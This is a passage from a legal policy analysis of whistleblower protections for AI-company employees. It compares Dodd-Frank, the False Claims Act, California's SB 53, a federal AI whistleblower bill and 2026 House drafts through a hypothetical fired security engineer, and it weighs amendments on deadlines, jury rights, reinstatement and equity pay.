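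The False Claims Act has no such requirement. It protects employees, contractors and agents who try to stop someone from cheating the federal government, including by complaining internally. They have three years from the retaliation to sue in federal court for reinstatement, double back pay and special damages, which can include distress. *AI in Healthcare* (2025), advice to employers from the law firm K&L Gates, gives the example of an AI test that wrongly labels normal results abnormal. A laboratory might then bill Medicare for unnecessary follow-up tests, and an employee who reports this may have protection. The engineer would need a similar link to government money, which she might have if her company sold the model to a federal agency and had falsely promised that it met the agency's security requirements. She would probably also have to prove that the company would not have dismissed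 her if she had not made the report, because several appeals courts apply that test to these claims.

SB 53 was written for AI companies, but it protects only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed who was eligible. These employees are protected only if they report a breach of the act or a danger from a "catastrophic" risk, which Sayidali and colleagues point out means more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage.

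The engineer might qualify if security was part of her job. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that includes how they protect unreleased models. If the company's framework promised tight control of staff accounts, she could say she had reported a breach of the act, without having to argue about how many people a stolen model might kill.

If SB 53 covers the whistleblower, its enforcement clauses are in some ways better than the bill's. She can sue in a California court without first complaining to an agency, and she probably has three years to do so under the state's general limit. SB 53 expressly applies the contributing-factor test and the employer's "clear and convincing" burden in court, while the bill leaves in doubt whether they apply there. A judge can order a temporary return to work on reasonable cause, and an appeal does not suspend that order.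 SB 53 provides for legal fees but does not double back pay.

California also has an older and broader law. According to LawAI, a legal research group, section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code protects private employees who report a violation of any federal, state or local law, either to the government or inside the company. The section would protect the engineer only if she reasonably believed the open accounts broke a law. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* describes both SB 53 and the bill as meaningful expansions because existing protections generally cover only reports of violations of law.

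| Law | Where she files | Last day to file | Back pay | Does it cover her warning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dodd-Frank | Federal court | 1 April 2030 | Double | No, because she did not tell the SEC |
| False Claims Act | Federal court | 1 April 2030 | Double | Only if it concerned fraud on the government |
| SB 53 | California court | Probably 1 April 2030 | Not doubled | Only if risk was part of her job and the report met SB 53's test |
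| The bill | Labor Department, then federal court after 180 days | 30 June 2027 for the complaint | Double | Yes, if her belief was reasonable |

Going straight to court costs an employee more than starting with a Labor Department complaint. The filing fee is only a few hundred dollars, but she would need a lawyer from the start and would get no free investigation. All of these laws award legal fees to an employee who wins, but an employee with a weak or small claim might still not find a lawyer.

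She might also never reach a jury, because her claim could be sent to arbitration. Dodd-Frank bans forced arbitration for SOX claims but not for its own retaliation claims, so Erin Daly's Dodd-Frank claim against Citigroup went to a private arbitrator. Courts have sent False Claims Act retaliation claims to arbitration too, and federal arbitration law would probably override any attempt by California to keep SB 53 claims in court. For an employee who signed an arbitration agreement when she was hired, the bill's ban on forced arbitration could matter more than the right to sue immediately.

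### The 2026 federal proposals

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), the best-developed alternative in Congress, copies the bill's procedure almost exactly. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released it as a discussion draft in June 2026. Section 113 has the same complaint to the Labor Department and the same right to move to federal court if the department has not issued a final decision within 180 days. It also has, in substance, the same jury right, court time limits, doubled back pay and ban on forced arbitration.

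The draft therefore shares the bill's weaknesses. It takes the 90-day filing deadline from AIR21 without stating it. It applies AIR21's burdens of proof to "a complaint filed with the Secretary of Labor" but doesn't mention them in its rules for court actions. It omits the words "de novo" and leaves open whether a court can enforce a preliminary order.

The draft differs from the bill mainly in what an employee can report. It defines an "AI violation" only as a breach of federal law and has no category for security vulnerabilities. It also covers disclosures protected under the federal employees' whistleblower law, which include a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. An AI company would argue that this phrase protects only government workers, though on that reading the addition would do almost nothing. The engineer would be safer showing that the open accounts broke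 one of the draft's rules for developers. Otherwise, she might have no claim to bring, even though the procedure is the same as under the bill.

The draft could also remove a faster route to court for Californians, because it would block states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a document from Trahan's office said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", partly to create federal whistleblower standards. The document added that state attorneys general would keep authority to enforce the standards, but section 113 gives them no role in retaliation cases. If a court read the ban to cover SB 53's whistleblower section, an employee who can now sue immediately would have to wait 180 days. The draft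 preserves state laws of general application, so section 1102.5 should still apply.

Bills in Congress have since moved away from overriding state laws. The draft's six sponsors also sponsored the FRONTIER Act, which the House referred to committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). By December, Trahan had a revised version, and two stronger frontier bills had appeared. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that none of the three would preempt stronger state laws.

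Sayidali and colleagues describe the protections in the Grassley and Coons amendment to the defense bill as nearly identical to those in the whistleblower bill, so the amendment does not offer a different enforcement model. According to the Congressional Record, the Senate ordered the amendment "to lie on the table" when Grassley and Coons submitted it. That order did not reject the amendment, and senators could still take it up later.

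### Jury rights and the Department's judges

All of these proposals rely on the Labor Department's judges, and employers have new constitutional arguments against using them. The SEC had imposed a $300,000 penalty on the hedge fund manager George Jarkesy for fraud, after a hearing before its own judge. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held, six to three, that he had a Seventh Amendment right to a jury. The Court reasoned that the SEC's claim resembled an ordinary fraud suit, and that a penalty meant to punish and deter was the kind of remedy courts of law had traditionally awarded.

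Some parts of the engineer's award would be more open to challenge than others. In *NLRB v. Jones & Laughlin Steel* (1937), the Court upheld agency orders for reinstatement and back pay made without a jury. But juries traditionally decide damages for distress, and a company could argue that doubling her back pay is punishment. If she won $700,000 in doubled back pay and $100,000 for distress, the company could challenge the $350,000 added by doubling and the $100,000, which together are more than half the award before interest and fees.

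The Department's best answer is that Congress created this claim as part of a regulatory scheme. In 1977 the Supreme Court allowed an agency to impose workplace safety penalties without a jury, and in *Jarkesy* the Court distinguished that decision without overruling it. But in the 1977 case the government was enforcing its own rules. A contested AIR21 hearing looks more like a private lawsuit, because it is usually between an employee and a company, without OSHA taking part.

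A Third Circuit decision from July 2025 shows that the risk to the Department is real. The court held that the Department could not use its own judges to order Sun Valley Orchards, a New Jersey farm, to pay more than $500,000 in penalties and back wages over its treatment of temporary foreign workers. It reasoned that the claim was too much like a suit for breach of contract. The case did not involve a whistleblower, and retaliation claims come from statute more than from contract, but an employer in New Jersey or Pennsylvania would cite it.

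Another challenge concerns the judges' job security. The Department can remove an administrative law judge only for good cause, as determined by a separate board whose members have also had legal protection from removal. Employers argue that these two layers of protection leave the president too little control. The Fifth Circuit accepted that argument about the SEC's judges in 2022, in Jarkesy's case, and the Supreme Court did not decide it. The Ninth Circuit upheld the protection for the Labor Department's judges in 2021, in *Decker Coal v. Pehringer*, a miner's benefits case. In February 2025 the Justice Department told Congress that it would no longer defend multiple layers of protection for such judges.

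District courts have divided in whistleblower cases. The Texas court ruled for Kinder Morgan on removal grounds in December 2025, while the North Carolina court rejected Perdue's challenge in March 2026. The Administrative Review Board is poorly placed to settle the matter because its governing order bars it from ruling on the validity of the Department's regulations, and agencies generally leave the constitutionality of statutes to courts. Since *Axon v. FTC* (2023), employers have been able to challenge an agency's structure in district court without waiting for the agency's proceeding to finish.

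An engineer in California could rely on *Decker Coal*, while one in Texas would face a greater risk of a court stopping her hearing. Either could avoid the removal problem by moving to federal court after 180 days, because the Constitution provides a district judge's tenure.

The jury problem is different because only the employee can use the kick-out. Either side can have a jury if she moves the case to federal court, but the company cannot get one if she stays with the agency, and her consent to an agency hearing does not waive the company's rights. A company that lost before the Board could then ask a court of appeals, more than two years after she filed her complaint, to throw out the award.

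Congress could let employers move the case to court as well. That would answer the objection, but a wealthy company could then force an employee without a lawyer into an expensive trial. Limiting the Department to ordering reinstatement and single back pay would also reduce the risk, but it would give up the doubled award that AMLA and the bill provide. A fallback clause would do less harm. If a court ruled that the company was entitled to a jury, the employee's claim would transfer to district court with its original filing date. She would keep the cheaper process unless a challenge succeeded, and even then she would not miss the filing deadline.

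### More time to file and earlier access to court

The easiest improvement would be to extend the filing deadline from 90 to 180 days. The engineer's deadline would move from 30 June to 28 September 2027, the same date as for a SOX claim over the same dismissal. Moberly found that a third of the employees who lost SOX cases before the judges had missed the old 90-day limit, which is strong evidence for the change. Congress has already made the same change to SOX.

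Employers could reply that memories fade and that a company needs to know which dismissals it must defend. Waiting also delays the rest of the process. If the engineer complained on the last day, she could not sue until 27 March 2028, four months later than if she had complained on 1 June. Still, an employee who wants to move quickly can file early under either limit, and one who is looking for work or a lawyer needs the extra three months. Gitau and colleagues propose a dozen changes to the bill, but they do not propose changing the 90-day limit.

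The bill could go further by letting the engineer choose between the Department and a lawsuit from the first day. She could then sue in April 2027 instead of late November. Someone who had never heard of AIR21 could also rely on the three-year limit. The engineer would no longer lose her claim by ignoring an OSHA dismissal, provided the bill let her sue regardless of what the Department had decided.

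The argument against letting employees go straight to federal court is that companies would face lawsuits that a short investigation might have settled or ended. About a fifth of SOX cases settled at OSHA between FY2018 and FY2023, and some of those employees might have spent much of their money on lawyers if they had sued instead. A suit filed in the first week would also put the company's security problems on the public record before anyone had checked them. Making direct filing optional would answer most of these objections, because employees who wanted the free investigation could still have it.

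A related objection came up in earlier debates over access to judges and courts. According to Safety+Health's *House hearing addresses whistleblower reform, victims’ rights*, Jordan Barab, a senior OSHA official, praised provisions in the Protecting America's Workers Act that would let employees take their cases from OSHA to a judge, and later to district court, when the Department missed its deadlines. The attorney Lloyd Chinn warned that the provisions would overwhelm the judges and the Board. His warning makes sense for employees who go from OSHA to the judges, but it has little force against direct lawsuits, which would reduce the workload of the judges and the Board.

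Gitau and colleagues want direct access to federal court for a smaller group, people who test a company's models from outside. For example, a researcher at an independent evaluation organization might discover that an AI developer reported its test results selectively. If the developer gives her organization access without paying for the work, the bill may not treat the developer as her employer. Gitau and colleagues would cover anyone with access to a nonpublic system under a written agreement and let them sue in federal court if the Labor Department route "is not appropriate".

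The gap is real, but under that test, a researcher who sued and was told that she should have gone to the Department might already have missed the 90-day deadline. Letting her choose either the Department or court would be safer. The remedy needs work too, because a developer that never paid her owes her no back pay to double. Her loss would more likely be a canceled project or damage to her career, so compensatory damages would matter most.

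### Getting her job back during the case

Exxon ignored OSHA's order in *Gulden*, and the obvious fix is to let courts enforce preliminary orders. Congress could do this by adding a few words to the bill, without changing AIR21 for airline workers. The engineer could then take an OSHA reinstatement order to a judge, and the company would risk contempt if it refused to obey.

Employers would object that OSHA issues these orders before anyone has cross-examined a witness, although the company can respond to the evidence first, as the Supreme Court required in *Brock v. Roadway Express*. The greater weakness is that this amendment would rarely apply, since OSHA made only nine SOX merit findings in six years.

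Gitau and colleagues propose a court order instead, based on a California provision that lets the state's Labor Commissioner ask a judge for temporary relief on reasonable cause. They also cite the federal Mine Act, which lets a miner return to his job while the case continues unless his complaint is frivolous. A judge's injunction is easier to enforce than an investigator's order. But if only the government could ask for one, the engineer would depend on the Department's lawyers, who have fewer staff than in FY2025.

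SB 53 avoids that by letting the employee petition the court herself. Congress should copy this version because it would work even if OSHA was slow or had found against her. A company might object that reasonable cause is too low a standard for returning someone to sensitive work. The judge could address this by ordering the company to pay her without restoring her access, and could require a bond if the company might be unable to recover the money.

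Time is shortest for employees on work visas. If the engineer held an H-1B visa, she would normally have at most 60 days after losing her job to find another sponsor, change her status or leave the country. That period would end on 31 May 2027, the day before she files in the running example. Without further protection, she could win reinstatement to a job she could no longer legally do. Gitau and colleagues propose that the Department of Homeland Security grant her work authorization and protection from removal if she makes a credible showing. Both would last up to two years and be renewable while her case was pending. Opponents would say this gives foreign workers a reason to file weak complaints. The strength of that objection would depend largely on how strictly officials applied "credible".

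### Staff, money and technical advice

Dedicated investigators would not be expensive. Two could handle 50 AI complaints a year for about $640,000, assuming each handles roughly 26 cases and costs about $322,000, the per-employee cost of the proposed Office of Civil Rights. They could learn once what access controls and safety tests are, rather than with every case.

There might be fewer than 50 complaints, since OSHA docketed only 25 under AMLA in three fiscal years. Specialists with nothing to do would be hard to defend while other employees were waiting. Congress could instead require the Department to name a few trained people who would take AI cases first and other cases when they had time. Either version would need money from the appropriations committees, because a whistleblower law can authorize spending without providing the money. The hearing office would also have to grow to shorten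 the 14 months or more before a judge, because faster investigations would not affect that stage.

Technical advisers would provide expertise that extra investigators could not. The draft Great American AI Act would codify the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body that tests models, but doesn't connect it to the whistleblower procedure. Congress could let OSHA and the judges send the Center written questions, much as the Treasury can take part in money-laundering cases.

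The questions would have to be narrow. In the engineer's case, an adviser could explain what the staff accounts allowed and whether a trained security engineer could reasonably have feared theft. An adviser asked whether the model was actually safe might decide a question that the law deliberately leaves out. The Center also depends on cooperation from the companies it tests, which could make employees doubt its neutrality, so both sides should be able to see and challenge the questions and answers. This process would slow some cases, so the Department should use it only when ordinary records and witnesses cannot settle the point.

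### What the bill's supporters and critics want

Sayidali and colleagues call the bill the strongest of the current proposals, mainly because it protects warnings about dangers that are still legal. They also argue that good whistleblower laws target the particular ways an industry keeps people quiet. The AI proposals, they say, leave three significant gaps that tools from other federal laws could close. Their main example of how AI companies keep people quiet is the case of Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher who in 2024 risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

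A month earlier, the same three writers had published their detailed amendments with Gitau, in which equity is prominent. Their paper cites self-reported figures that put median pay for Anthropic's engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. Adding "equity or equity-like compensation" to the definition of back pay would make clear that the engineer's lost shares count, which would raise her award in the earlier example from $1 million to $1.3 million. The sponsors should also specify a valuation date, because the added words don't establish which day's share price to use.

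Gitau and colleagues would also presume retaliation when an employer acts against an employee within 90 days of a report, as California does. The engineer lost her job a month after her report, so the company would have to disprove the link. Timing that close already helps her a great deal before the Department. The presumption would be more useful in federal court, where the bill's burden of proof is uncertain. But it would strengthen employers' objection that a worker who expects dismissal can protect herself by reporting something first. The proposed wording also needs repair, because it applies to an action "prohibited under subsection (a)", and that subsection prohibits only actions taken because of a report, which is what the employee wants to presume.

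The group's boldest proposal is a civil penalty of up to 1% of a company's worldwide annual revenue for each violation. At $5 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $50 million, about 60 times the engineer's total of $825,000. A penalty that large would matter to a company for which her award is trivial. But the Labor Secretary would impose it after an agency hearing, without a jury, which makes it the part of the plan most likely to fail after *Jarkesy*. Letting the Attorney General seek the penalty in federal court, with a jury, would avoid the problem. Criminal penalties, which the group also wants, would already require a court and a jury.

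A further amendment, modeled on an SEC rule, would bar companies from impeding reports, including through confidentiality agreements. It could help people who stay silent because they signed such agreements. But the Labor Department process starts when a worker complains of retaliation, and someone who stays silent usually hasn't suffered any. The SEC can bring cases under its rule itself, and the AI version would need an agency with the same power.

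Employers' lawyers have focused on the bill's scope. Fisher Phillips' *Congress Considers AI Whistleblower Law* (2025) warned that companies could face complaints about allegedly biased algorithms, weak safeguards or "other subjective concerns". The firm suggested that industry groups comment on whether the bill should cover every employer that uses AI or only developers. Limiting it to developers would reduce the caseload and make specialist investigators more practical, but it would exclude a hospital technician who reports that an AI tool is misreading cancer tests, even though that danger to public health is as clear as most of those inside AI companies.

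The bill has broad support. Senator Grassley's office lists backers including the National Employment Law Project, Public Knowledge and the Secure AI Project. It is less clear how much these allies would give up for it. In September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined Public Citizen, Common Cause and others in a letter to Senate leaders on AI legislation. They demanded, as a minimum, binding safety standards, independent audits and room for stronger state laws. They wrote that whistleblower protections "deserve Congress's attention" but did not include them in that minimum.
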